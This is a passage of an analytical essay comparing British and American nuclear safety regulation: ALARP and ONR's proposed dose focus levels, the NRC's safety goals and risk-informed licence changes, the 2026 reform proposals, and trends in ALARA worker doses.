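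The comparison is weaker than it looks. On the no-threshold model, which the government says it will keep, 2.7 mSv a year carries a risk of about 1 in 7,400, which is higher than the level HSE calls unacceptable for the public. People live with that dose because they cannot avoid most of it and choose some of it, such as X-rays. That does not entitle a company to add to it without good reason. If the model is right, cutting a dose from 0.1 mSv to 0.02 mSv also has a small health benefit. Critics have a better argument when they point to the model's uncertainty. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), which developed the system that most countries use, says that the effects of very low doses are uncertain and warns against using such doses to calculate numbers of deaths.

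### Stopping at the objective

Under the 2014 principles, once an operator reaches the objective, ONR treats further examination of the safety case as a poor use of its time. On paper, the operator's duty does not change, and the law still requires a higher standard if one is reasonably practicable. But an operator may stop well short of the objective if the next measure would be grossly disproportionate.

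How disproportionate the cost must be depends on where the plant's risk falls between the Basic Safety Level and the Basic Safety Objective. Fingleton reports a rule of thumb that the operator of a new plant at the Basic Safety Level may refuse a measure only if it costs ten times the value of the risk removed. At the objective the factor is 1, so the test is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with no bias towards safety.

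The rule does not specify the factor in the middle of the range, where it matters most. In the earlier example of four designs, the level is 1 in 10,000 and the objective is one in a million. If the factor falls linearly with the risk, it is about 3.6 at design B, and the firm may refuse to move to design C, which costs four times its benefit. If the factor instead falls to about a third with every tenfold cut in risk, it is about 5.5 at B, and the firm must build C. Expected deaths are 0.15 under the first reading and 0.05 under the second, and an inspector could defend either reading.

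Design D is exactly at the objective. Its remaining risk is 0.005 expected deaths over 50 years. At £2m for each death avoided, removing that risk entirely would be worth £10,000, so the firm need not spend more than that to do it. An inspector who pressed for further cuts would probably use more than £10,000 of staff time.

This holds because only 100 people are near the plant. If 100,000 people each faced a risk of one in a million a year, the plant would cause five expected deaths over the same period. A measure that halved the risk would be worth £5m, and a firm that refused to pay £1m for it would be breaking the law even though the risk was exactly at the objective. ONR's separate target for accidents that kill 100 or more people covers part of this problem, and routine doses usually fall quickly with distance, so few people receive close to the highest dose. But the example shows why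 a firm can meet a fixed individual risk target and still have to do more under Parliament's duty.

### The complaint that objectives became targets

Fingleton argues that operators and inspectors in British nuclear regulation now concentrate on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable", so the duty can require ever lower risks for negligible benefit. This is the opposite of designers treating a risk limit as an allowance and using all of it.

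Part of his explanation is the wording of ONR's guidance. It says that objectives "reflect modern standards and expectations", and the word "objective" suggests something to aim for, although defenders say the objectives only tell inspectors when to stop. Few operators want to explain to their regulator why they have fallen short of a modern standard, so everybody treats the objective as compulsory.

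Fingleton also finds the objectives out of line with practice elsewhere. ICRP and the UK Health Security Agency recommend that planners keep the public dose from a single new source below 0.3 mSv a year, and Canadian and Japanese operators typically work with figures of 0.1 to 0.3 mSv. These are planning ceilings, and planners are supposed to go below them where they reasonably can. The British 0.02 mSv was meant as the level at which the regulator stops scrutinising the dose. The comparison holds only if operators treat 0.02 mSv as a ceiling too, as Fingleton says they do.

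His most striking evidence of a ratchet is from 2006, when regulators updated the Safety Assessment Principles and lowered the dose objectives because average doses in the industry had fallen. ONR itself notes that estimates of the risk from radiation had not changed significantly.

The objective changed in 2006 because regulators had used one number both to mark a risk too small to be worth their time and to describe what a good modern plant achieves. The threshold for regulators' attention should not change when the industry improves, since a one-in-a-million risk is as small as it was before. What a good plant achieves does change, and the law partly reflects this, because a dose that several plants have already reached is probably reasonably practicable for the next one. Using one number for both gives operators a reason not to improve, because any voluntary reduction may become the next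 edition's objective. The 2006 change probably mattered more for workers than for the public, because the public objective is calculated from the one-in-a-million risk, regardless of the doses the industry achieves.

Relevant good practice can become stricter in the same way. If inspectors judge each new plant against the latest one, every new feature becomes a requirement even though nobody has found a larger risk. Operators rarely resist, according to Fingleton, because complying takes less effort than arguing, and new entrants to the British market also worry about their reputation with ONR. Operators calculate risks in great detail but seldom weigh them against the cost of a measure, so most ALARP decisions rest on qualitative argument.

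Two of Fingleton's cases concern the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, which Hitachi-GE submitted to ONR for approval. In the first, some inspectors objected to a fuel pool on the reactor's operating deck, a standard feature of such designs. They cited as good practice a 30 cm lift limit at Sizewell B, a fundamentally different kind of reactor. The alternatives they raised included a ramp that needed a 230-metre structure, and some would have increased the risk. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after much extra time and money had been spent.

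In the other case, the designers added high-efficiency air filters to the ventilation of the radioactive waste building and the fuel handling area. Fingleton calls the change expensive and puts the dose reduction at a ten-thousandth of the legal limit. If he means the public limit, that is 0.0001 mSv a year. If 10,000 people each received that full reduction for 60 years, the no-threshold model would predict 0.003 fewer deaths, worth £6,000. Even a disproportion factor of 10 would justify spending only £60,000.

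The gross disproportion test, properly applied, would almost certainly have let the designers refuse the filters, and it did let them keep the fuel pool, though the process was slow. These cases are better evidence that people were not applying the test than that it is too strict. Existing law also allowed the Atomic Weapons Establishment to save about £94m and nine months on one programme by arguing for proportionate earthquake protection.

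Outsiders cannot check much of this because Fingleton left out references for the cases and for what people told the Taskforce, so that people would speak openly. He describes the dose targets as one of several reasons for Britain's high nuclear costs, but his chapter on risk does not estimate how much the targets add to the price of a plant. Delay, a shrunken supply chain and one-off designs quite possibly account for far more.

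### ONR's reply and the critics of reform

ONR concedes much of the cultural complaint in its *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report* (2025). It accepts that operators seldom challenge its decisions, although it publishes procedures for doing so. It also describes a review of its culture that it commissioned from Alliance Manchester Business School in 2023. The reviewers praised ONR's expertise and independence but found a tendency towards perfectionism and risk aversion.

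Paul Fyfe, ONR's director of regulation futures, repeated the point to MPs in April 2026, at a hearing recorded in the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee's *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026). He said staff had sometimes looked for perfection when they should have asked what was good enough. He expected ONR's revised guidance to be 30% to 40% shorter. But he saw nothing in the Taskforce's report calling for lower safety standards, and he said the existing standards would remain.

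Lizzi Collinge, the MP whose constituency includes Heysham's two ageing nuclear power stations, pressed Fyfe on whether ONR went too far. She objected to operators having to prove that the control rods alone could shut a reactor down in a one-in-10,000-year earthquake, without counting the backup systems that inject nitrogen or boron. Fyfe replied that ONR followed international good practice. Mustafa Latif-Aramesh, a lawyer who served on the Taskforce, told the same hearing that none of its proposals would mean accepting an unsafe reactor. He said the Taskforce wanted to stop regulators from delaying a design that already runs safely abroad for the sake of a fraction of a percentage point.

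Some of ONR's guidance already works against the ratchet. *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* tells inspectors that "good" practice means good enough to meet the law, not the best available, and that a practice must suit the circumstances. An inspector who followed it would have had difficulty citing Sizewell B's lift limit against a boiling water reactor. The guide also lets an operator use a completed plant as the template for the next without reopening ALARP arguments that ONR has accepted, as long as the overall risk is low. The operator must still learn from experience and may have to make some changes.

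Others dispute the diagnosis. Stop Sizewell C, which opposes a new power station beside Sizewell B, argues in its *Evidence to Nuclear Regulatory Task Force* (2025) that nuclear regulation "generally succeeds in being proportionate". Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex, in a brief reposted as nuclear-news' *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), argue that the reforms rest on assumption instead of evidence and play down the risks to safety. Neither these critics nor the operators whose complaints Fingleton collected are neutral about nuclear power.

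The 39 Essex Chambers commentary *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?* argues that British nuclear law has long judged proportionality from a cautious starting point. If ministers describe caution as inefficiency, they move that starting point, and regulators may come to carry out the same legal duties quite differently. That change would not need an Act of Parliament.

### Treating low risks as ALARP

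The Taskforce considered giving operators a "safe harbour", a fixed dose at which the law would treat a risk as ALARP. It preferred a softer version in which ministers would define the bands for nuclear power themselves, then direct ONR and the Environment Agency to treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons to the contrary".

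Nothing would change directly for an operator above that level. Below it, the burden of proof that *Edwards* placed on the dutyholder would move to the regulator. Suppose a plant exposes 1,000 neighbours to a risk of death of one in a million a year for 60 years, or 0.06 expected deaths, and a £10,000 modification would halve the risk. The expected 0.03 deaths averted are valued at £60,000, so the present law requires the modification, even though no inspector is likely to ask for it. Under the proposed direction, the operator could decline it.

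The government accepted the Taskforce's recommendations in principle, but it has not issued the direction. It left the definitions to its expert panel and said it would take further action if the panel's work did not achieve what the Taskforce intended. The panel's statement is supposed to clarify what operators must do about risks in the bottom band. It was due in June but does not appear to have been published yet.

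The government has also told the panel to leave alone the no-threshold model, the legal dose limits and HSE's framework. Dividing HSE's broadly acceptable risk of one in a million by the model's 5% per sievert gives 0.02 mSv. The panel can arrive at a higher dose only by deciding that "broadly acceptable" means a risk above one in a million for nuclear power, or by no longer basing the dose figure on the risk.

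ONR has in effect already cut the link. It began revising its principles in September 2025, before the Taskforce's final report, and published the draft for consultation on 27 July 2026. The draft renames the targets "risk indicators" and merges two of them, reducing the number from nine to eight. It also renames Basic Safety Objectives "Regulatory Focus Levels", which describes what inspectors do rather than what operators should aim for, and raises four of the dose figures.

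| Dose | 2014 objective | Proposed focus level |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, staff on site who do not work with radiation | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| Yearly, anyone off the site | 0.02 mSv | 0.1 mSv |
| From a fault the plant must be able to handle, on site | 0.1 mSv | 0.5 mSv |
| From a fault the plant must be able to handle, off site | 0.01 mSv | 0.1 mSv |

In its consultation document, ONR justifies the new public figure by the doses that people could receive around existing and modern plants and by how accurately those doses can be measured, not by a level of risk. On the no-threshold model, 0.1 mSv a year carries a risk of five in a million, but ONR's draft still sets the lower boundary of the tolerable band at one in a million and uses the focus level to mark that boundary. This inconsistency will probably remain until the panel reports. Regulators lowered the objectives in 2006 without any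 new evidence about harm, and ONR now proposes to raise them, again without such evidence.

Fyfe's assurance to MPs in April that standards would remain is hard to reconcile with a fivefold increase three months later, unless "standards" means only the legal duty. The draft keeps that duty, requiring operators to provide the highest level of safety that is reasonably practicable. But its account of the risk framework no longer includes the warning that an operator may not simply stop at the lower mark. It tells inspectors not to seek improvements below the focus level, and only to check that the operator's estimate of the risk is credible.

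### Ceiling or allowance?

The draft does not change the ceiling for doses between 0.1 mSv and the legal limit of 1 mSv a year. An operator whose neighbours receive 0.5 mSv a year must still show inspectors why it cannot reduce that dose further.

Below 0.1 mSv, inspectors will not enforce the legal duty, and private claims are unlikely to fill the gap. The National Coal Board had to defend itself because a rock fall had visibly killed Joseph Edwards. A cancer caused by a low dose of radiation looks like any other cancer, so a claimant could hardly ever show that the operator's failure to reduce the dose further had made the difference. In practice, the draft raises the allowance from a fiftieth of the public limit to a tenth.

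The added risk is small. If 1,000 people received 0.1 mSv a year for 60 years instead of 0.02 mSv, the model predicts 0.24 more deaths, and preventing them would be worth about £0.5m. Many engineering changes at a nuclear plant would cost more than that, and 1,000 is a generous estimate of how many people would receive the highest dose. There is a reasonable case for inspectors not pursuing such small risks. But a cheap measure would sometimes be worth taking, and no one would hold the operator to account for not taking it.

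It is uncertain whether operators would use the extra room. Fingleton's evidence suggests that they currently do more than the law requires, which weakens the concern that they will do less. But the government wants that culture to change. The Chancellor wrote to the industry and its regulators in 2026 and, Latif-Aramesh told MPs, asked each organisation how it would increase its appetite for risk within the law. Fingleton also wants operators to make more use of cost-benefit analysis. An operator that calculates costs carefully and knows where inspectors stop is much closer to the cost-cutting firm in the four designs than today's cautious operators are.

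The Taskforce's proposed direction would go further than ONR's draft because it would weaken the duty in law as well as in practice. How much further depends on the risk level that ministers define as "broadly acceptable", a definition they could change. At one in a million, the direction would protect only design D, and the firm at the example plant would still have to justify stopping at B or C. At 30 in a million, it would also protect design B, and the firm could refuse the step to C without justifying its decision, leaving three times as many expected deaths as under C.

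There is pressure to raise the number. In November 2026 the World Nuclear Association, an industry body, called on ICRP, governments and regulators to adopt a simpler approach to very low doses that is proportionate to the risk. ONR expects to publish its final principles in December 2026 and to update them after the panel reports. If ministers do then issue the direction, much will depend on its exception for "strong and compelling reasons". A cheap measure that would clearly save lives ought to count as one, but Fingleton does not define the phrase.

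## American nuclear safety goals and permitted increases in risk

American law has no equivalent of the ALARP duty for reactor accidents. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civil reactors, must ensure that every plant gives the public "adequate protection". The NRC has to justify any demand beyond that minimum, whereas a British operator has to justify refusing one. The NRC also has numerical safety goals stricter than the legal minimum. Since 1998 it has let operators apply to raise a plant's risk by small amounts, so they can use part of the margin above the minimum as an allowance.

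### The 1986 goals

*Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) traces the goals to recommendations by the presidential commission on the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The NRC adopted a trial version in 1983, evaluated it for two years and issued the final policy statement in August 1986.

The statement has two qualitative goals. People should bear no significant additional risk to life and health from a nuclear plant. The risk to society should be no greater than that from other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to the risks society faces.

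Two numerical objectives make these goals more precise. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes. Americans' yearly risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 and their risk of fatal cancer about 2 in 1,000, so the objectives come to 5 in 10 million and 2 in a million a year. Both are close to one in a million, the level at which British inspectors stop asking for further reductions. Many industry commenters had asked for 1% instead of 0.1%.

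Estimating deaths requires modeling the accident, the release, the weather and the evacuation, so the NRC usually relies on the frequencies of two earlier events. Core damage frequency is the chance, per year of operation, of an accident that severely damages the reactor's fuel. The NRC uses a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 as a proxy for the cancer objective. Large early release frequency is the corresponding chance of a large release of radioactive material before people nearby can shelter or leave. Its benchmark, 1 in 100,000, is a proxy for the prompt-death objective.

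Each of these substitutes assumes a limit on how likely an accident is to kill people nearby, found by dividing the objective by the substitute frequency. A plant with a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 meets the prompt-death objective if such a release would give an average neighbour no more than a 5% chance of prompt death. A plant with a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 meets the cancer objective if core damage would give an average person in the area no more than a 2% chance of fatal cancer. The second condition is easier to meet when the containment building keeps in most of the radioactive material.

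The goals cover only deaths among the public and, as NRC staff have noted, leave out the environment and worker protection. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the Japanese authorities evacuated more than 100,000 people, although radiation killed few of them, if any. A plant could meet both objectives and still have an appreciable chance of a similar accident.

### Goals above a legal minimum

Adequate protection has no numerical definition, and in practice the NRC presumes that a plant provides it if the plant complies with the regulations. The 1986 statement, as Travers points out, "was not a regulation", so a plant with a core damage frequency of 3 in 10,000 would concern the NRC but would not be breaking the law. Estimates of accident risk were too uncertain in 1986 to serve as a pass-or-fail test, and the Commission believed that plants meeting its rules were already safe enough. It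 wanted the goals mainly to check whether the rules as a whole were too lax or too strict.

The backfit rule limits what the NRC can demand of a plant that already has a licence. To impose a change that goes beyond adequate protection, the NRC must show that it would substantially increase the overall protection of the public and that the benefit justifies the cost. This test does not apply if the change is necessary for adequate protection or brings the plant into line with existing rules. The original 1985 rule let the NRC weigh costs even when deciding what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaigning group, sued, and a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1987. The NRC reissued it without that feature the following year.

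The four designs show how far this is from ALARP. If the firm already runs design B, a British inspector can expect it to move up to design C. An American regulator could not require that move, because it would have to show that £200,000 of benefit justified £800,000 of cost. If the firm were running design A, the move to B would pass on cost, but the regulator would also have to prove that the gain was substantial. In most cases the firm could stay at the level of risk accepted when it was first licensed.

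### The guide that lets risk rise

By the mid-1990s operators were complaining that prescriptive rules distracted them from the most important safety issues. Congress then pressed the NRC for more objective criteria and more freedom for operators in meeting them (Energy Innovation Reform Project, 2026). In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic risk assessment more widely, partly to remove unnecessary conservatism from its rules. These assessments estimate how often accidents will happen by combining the failure rates of a plant's equipment and staff.

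Regulatory Guide 1.174 followed in 1998, and its current edition is the NRC's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). An operator can use the guide to support a request to change its licence, for example to test valves less often or keep a pump out of service longer during repairs. The NRC sorts such requests into three regions by how much they would raise the plant's yearly risk.

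| Region | Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| III ("very small") | Below 1 in 1,000,000 | Below 1 in 10,000,000 | Considered without calculating the plant's total risk |
| II | 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 to 1 in 1,000,000 | Considered only if total core damage frequency is below 1 in 10,000 and total large early release frequency is below 1 in 100,000 |
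| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in 1,000,000 | Not normally considered |

If a plant's risk already appears to be well above the benchmarks, the NRC may ask why its operator should not be reducing it, even when the requested increase is in Region III. The boundaries between regions are deliberately approximate, so an operator whose request falls just inside Region I can argue that its estimate is pessimistic or leaves out some benefit.

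The NRC considered going further and letting operators drop every measure not needed for adequate protection if it did little for safety or cost more than it was worth. It chose instead to keep plants at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", because risk estimates are uncertain and operators keep discovering new problems. The safety goals define part of that margin, so an operator whose plant's risk is below the goal can let it rise some of the way towards the goal, but not past the goal towards the legal minimum level of safety.

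The numbers are one of five tests. The change must also comply with existing regulations unless the operator is asking for an exemption, it must leave enough safety margin in the engineering calculations, and the operator must monitor its effects afterwards. Finally, it must preserve defence in depth, meaning successive layers of protection, so that a failure nobody foresaw does not lead straight to a release. A risk assessment alone is not enough to ensure this because it leaves out whatever the analysts did not think of. The NRC cites the influence of a company's organisation and management as an example of something analysts cannot yet quantify.

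Emergency pumps at some boiling water reactors show why this test matters. After an accident, the pumps draw water from a pool that gets hotter as reactor power rises, and hot water can boil inside the pumps and stop them working. Some operators relied on pressure inside the containment building to prevent this, so a leak in the containment could also disable the cooling. One fault would then defeat two layers of protection, even if its estimated frequency was low. The Commission let the practice continue, but in March 2011 it told its staff to write more precise guidance on defence in depth, which appeared in the 2018 edition.

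Only when a request is close to the numerical boundaries does the guide require the operator to discuss whether it could practicably make the change with less added risk. For all requests, the benefits should be commensurate with the increase in risk. An operator well inside Region III need not show that it has looked for a safer version, so an increase of up to one in a million is close to a pure allowance.

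Operators also want to avoid core damage because it would destroy an expensive plant, but a small increase in risk costs them very little. If an accident would cost the owner $10bn, raising its annual probability by one in a million adds an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A 1,000-megawatt reactor selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour earns about $1m a day, so a change that avoids one day of shutdown every ten years is worth $100,000 a year to the owner. If harm to everybody else brought the total cost of an accident to $100bn, society's expected loss would also be about $100,000 a year, and the change would barely be worth making.

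### When small increases add up

A plant might have a core damage frequency of 20 in a million a year, a fifth of the benchmark, and its operator might request ten changes over several years, each adding 0.9 in a million. Each request would fall in Region III, so none would require a calculation of the plant's total risk. Together the changes would raise the core damage frequency by 45%, to 29 in a million. A single request for all ten would fall in Region II. A single request for twelve would add 10.8 in a million and fall in Region I, where the NRC would not normally consider it. The operator could make 88 such changes before the plant reached the benchmark of 100 in a million.

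Changes can also interact. In one hypothetical accident, the plant loses outside power, then its diesel generators fail, and then a backup pump fails. If the yearly chance of losing outside power is 0.02, the chance that the generators fail is 0.01, and the chance that the pump fails is 0.005, multiplying them gives 1 in a million a year.

The operator asks to test the generators less often, which raises their failure probability to 0.018. It also asks to keep the pump out of service for longer, which raises the pump's failure probability to 0.009. Measured against the original plant, each change adds 0.8 in a million and appears very small. Together they raise the frequency of this accident to 3.24 in a million, an increase of 2.24 rather than the sum of 1.6. If the operator updated its model after the first change, the second would add 1.44 in a million and fall in Region II.

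Each new request therefore needs a model of the plant that includes all earlier changes, not just a running total. The guide says the model should "optimally" include them, and requires operators to list the effects of any changes submitted for approval that their model does not yet include. For changes bundled into one request, the NRC also checks the combined increase, and operators should not use improvements against a rare accident to offset an increased risk of a more likely one. But the guide gives no figure for how much the sum may rise over many years of separate requests, so only the benchmarks for total risk eventually stop the growth.

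The guide does not cover changes that operators may make without the NRC's approval. Such changes enter the risk estimate only when the operator updates its model.

### What happened to the estimates

The published averages do not show the feared drift. By industry estimates, the average core damage frequency of American plants fell by more than half between the early 1990s and the mid-2000s, even though the NRC had begun approving increases in risk. Supporters of the risk-informed approach take the fall as evidence that the approach directs money and attention to the equipment that matters most. The fall is partly real, since operators fixed weaknesses that the assessments exposed and plants had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Some of it probably comes from more detailed models that dropped pessimistic assumptions, which lowers the estimate without making the plant safer.

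Recalculation can change an estimate far more than any change in Region III. In a report from about 2000, the Union of Concerned Scientists compared Watts Bar and Sequoyah, two Tennessee plants with the same Westinghouse design and the same owner. The first calculations put the likelihood of an accident at Watts Bar at 13 times that at Sequoyah, but some recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. The group also found that a backup shutdown system on General Electric reactors was much less reliable than the risk assessments had assumed. If an estimate can be wrong by a factor of six, an analyst can tell that a change is small but cannot say with much confidence how close the plant is to 1 in 10,000.

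The NRC's own risk models, which cover every operating plant, are also incomplete. In 2024, only 23 of the 67 included fire. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *UCS's Standard for Nuclear Power Safety* says that nearly four dozen reactors had never met fire protection rules adopted in 1981, and that owners were running plants below the NRC's safety standards. On this view, making plants comply with existing rules matters more than calculating small increases in risk.

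Power uprates, which allow a reactor to run above its original output, are the clearest case of operators using spare margin to produce something valuable. The NRC has approved more than 150 since the 1970s. A reactor running at higher power has more heat in its fuel after a shutdown, so operators have less time to restore cooling, although the calculated increase in risk is usually small. The extra electricity may well justify that risk, but the backfit rule makes it hard for the NRC to recover the margin later unless it finds that adequate protection is at stake.

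### Executive Order 14300 and the 2026 proposals

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, which directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and guidance. The NRC had nine months to propose new rules and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to finish them. Behr (2025) reported in *Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation* that nuclear experts warned of serious consequences if the agency lost its independence and safety suffered.

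The NRC has so far kept its 1986 goals, and it now proposes to rely more heavily on the measures that stand in for them. Under the existing rule, 10 CFR 50.59, an operator can alter its plant without NRC approval if, among other conditions, the alteration causes no "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. When the NRC wrote that test in 1999, it did not let operators use risk assessments to meet it. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026, proposes to allow this if the operator's risk model has passed review in an earlier application and the change maintains defence in depth and safety margins.

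The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), a letter from the NRC's independent expert advisers, gives the thresholds for changes that operators approve themselves. Each change must add less than 5 in 10 million to core damage frequency and less than 5 in 100 million to large early release frequency, and total risk must stay below the two familiar benchmarks. Each threshold is half the upper edge of Region III, which is a sensible precaution when nobody at the NRC reviews the change first. But the plant in the example could make about 160 changes of nearly that size before its core damage frequency reached 100 in a million. If all of America's roughly 95 reactors went from 20 to 100 in a million, the expected interval between core damage accidents would fall from about 530 years to about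 105.

Operators are unlikely to find 160 worthwhile changes of that size, and many changes reduce risk. The NRC argues that if operators approved their own changes, both they and the agency could concentrate on what matters for safety. It estimates that the whole reform package would save $1.86bn. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the change in principle, because decades of peer review have made the operating plants' risk models more trustworthy. It is more worried about defence in depth and safety margins, where the draft guidance asks operators to document their reasoning but gives few criteria for judging it. NRC staff currently check those judgements when they review requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174. The committee recommends that they instead audit the first self-approved changes and tighten the guidance if necessary.

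Such audits could also catch accumulation if inspectors compared a plant's current model with its model from several years earlier, rather than examining one change at a time. The order may weaken another check by cutting the advisory committee to the minimum its statute requires. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a planned rule to rescind some of the committee's functions.

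The order also tells the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for requiring changes to a reactor's design once construction has begun. The proposed rule does this for plants that use a pre-approved design or a factory manufacturing licence, which would make it harder for the NRC to require safety improvements at them. It would also give their owners more freedom to make their own changes.

Separate NRC licensing rules for new kinds of reactor took effect in April 2026. Some of these reactors have no solid core to damage, and in August the NRC published a draft guide, *Comprehensive Risk Metrics and Associated Risk Performance Objectives for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), on how developers can devise other measures of overall risk. The agency has also proposed to reconsider the ALARA duty for radiation doses.

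*A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (Nuclear News, 2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as saying that the proposed licensing rule "strips out rigid frameworks and unnecessary conservatism" to speed up new reactors and expand existing capacity. Some of that conservatism probably is unnecessary, but margin that looks unnecessary in a risk assessment may protect the plant against something the assessment leaves out. The NRC itself gave this reason in Regulatory Guide 1.174 for allowing only small increases in risk. The agency expected to issue the final rule in December 2026, according to *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a forum summary of its public meetings.

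## Radiation dose limits and the duty to stay below them

American law has a counterpart to ALARP for the radiation that workers and neighbours receive in normal operation. Anyone licensed to use radioactive material must keep doses below fixed limits and "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). In July 2026 the NRC proposed to keep the limits and drop the ALARA duty. American regulators have published workers' doses every year since 1969, so one can check whether licensees let doses rise to the limits while the duty applied.

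### Justification, optimisation and limits

ICRP bases its system of radiation protection on three principles. Under justification, an activity that exposes people to radiation must do more good than harm. Under optimisation, the formal name for ALARA, planners should keep the size of doses, the number of people exposed and the likelihood of exposure as low as reasonably achievable, taking economic and social factors into account. Dose limits cap what any one person may receive. The annual limits in Britain are 20 mSv for workers and 1 mSv for the public. In the United States they are 50 mSv and 1 mSv.

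Optimisation matters because the linear no-threshold model assumes that every dose carries some risk. At a risk of 5% per sievert, someone who received 50 mSv every year for 40 years would have about a 10% chance of dying from a radiation-induced cancer. A limit that high is defensible only if few people come near it. In 1990, ICRP cut its recommended worker limit from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years, with no more than 50 mSv in any one year. The NRC kept 50 mSv in its 1991 rules, citing its regulatory experience, and in 2012 its commissioners rejected a staff proposal to start work on a lower figure.

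Planners also use dose constraints, which apply to a single source or job and rule out options before anyone compares costs. For example, if ten workers have to overhaul a pump in a radioactive area and the constraint for the job is 5 mSv each, planners reject any option that would give a worker more than 5 mSv. The collective dose is the sum of all the workers' doses, measured in person-millisieverts.

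| Plan | Dose per worker | Collective dose | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra protection | 8 mSv | 80 person-mSv | none |
| Lead shielding | 4 mSv | 40 person-mSv | $8,000 |
| Shielding and rehearsals | 2 mSv | 20 person-mSv | $15,000 |
| Robot | 0.5 mSv | 5 person-mSv | $90,000 |

The constraint rules out the first plan. ALARA then requires the planners to compare the remaining plans, which means putting a monetary value on dose. If the constraint were a target, they would choose shielding alone, the cheapest plan left.

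The NRC prices radiation dose by multiplying the value of a statistical life by the chance that a unit of dose causes a fatal cancer. This gives $5,200 per person-rem in 2014 dollars, or $520 per person-mSv (a rem is 10 mSv). At a 5% risk of fatal cancer per sievert, that is about $10m for each death averted. The rehearsals avert 20 person-mSv, worth $10,400, and cost $7,000, so the planners should hold them. The robot would avert another 15 person-mSv, worth $7,800, but would cost $75,000, so they may reject it. Each worker receives 2 mSv, which is 40% of the constraint and 4% of the American limit.

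The price alone would not protect individuals, because a collective dose is the same however people share it. If one specialist did the whole job and received 19 mSv, the collective dose would be slightly lower than with the rehearsed team, and the cost would probably be lower too. That plan would comply with both countries' annual limits, and only the constraint prevents it.

### Fifty years of worker doses

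American reactor workers receive a small and shrinking fraction of their dose limit. The first two rows below come from the NRC's *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors 1979. Annual report* and *Occupational radiation exposure at commercial nuclear power reactors, 1980. Annual report*. The rest come from the latest volume in the series, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*, published in March 2026. The averages leave out workers with no measurable dose.

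| Year | Collective dose per reactor | Average dose per worker | Average as share of 50 mSv |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 5,930 person-mSv | 6 mSv | 12% |
| 1980 | 7,910 person-mSv | 7 mSv | 14% |
| 1994 | 2,030 person-mSv | 2.6 mSv | 5% |
| 2004 | 1,000 person-mSv | 1.5 mSv | 3% |
| 2014 | 710 person-mSv | 1.0 mSv | 2% |
| 2024 | 530 person-mSv | 0.9 mSv | 2% |

Many workers move between plants, and these averages count them once at each plant. Combining each person's doses raises the average to 3.0 mSv for 1994 and 1.4 mSv for 2024. The 2024 average is still under 3% of the limit.

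The averages do not hide a group of workers whom employers expose right up to the limit. Of the 42,352 people with a measurable dose across all the licensees in the 2024 report, only 522 received more than a quarter of the limit, seven received more than three-quarters, and nobody exceeded it. The highest dose was 44.5 mSv.

Industrial radiographers, who use radioactive sources to look for flaws in welds, come closest to their dose limit. Those who travel to temporary job sites averaged 5.7 mSv in 2024, about four times the figure for reactor workers, although employers have the same duty to keep both groups' doses as low as reasonably achievable. The radiographers' work is harder to shield, so their lowest reasonably achievable dose may be higher. Of these 1,996 radiographers, 97 received more than 20 mSv, the British limit, but only five received more than 40 mSv, so employers do not seem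 to be treating the radiographers' own limit as an allowance.

### What else could explain low doses

Low doses do not prove that the duty to stay below the limits worked. In the earlier example of four designs, a cost-cutting firm lets risk rise to the limit only if doing so saves money. If the cheapest way to run a reactor already keeps doses low, the limit has no effect, and perhaps ALARA has none either.

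There is good evidence that cheap operation and low doses go together. Workers receive most of their dose during outages, when they open the reactor to refuel and maintain it. The River Bend reactor in Louisiana was shut down for about 148 days in 2023 and recorded a collective dose of 2,930 person-mSv. In 2024 it had no outage and recorded 273 person-mSv. Owners also have a financial reason to keep outages short, since each day costs them about $1m in lost sales. American reactors produced 79% of their maximum output in 1994 and 93% in 2024.

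After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, operators had to modify their plants, often in radioactive areas. NRC lists the completion of that work among the reasons for the fall since 1994, along with programmes through which operators share ways of reducing exposure.

Fuel that leaks less and water chemistry that leaves less radioactive material on the pipes probably lowered doses as well. These changes are hard to classify because operators adopted some of them partly to meet the ALARA duty.

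Plant closures explain little of the 77% fall in the industry's total dose. The number of reactors in the data fell from 107 to 93, which alone would have cut the total by 13%. Liability is also a weak explanation, because cancers are so hard to trace to a dose.

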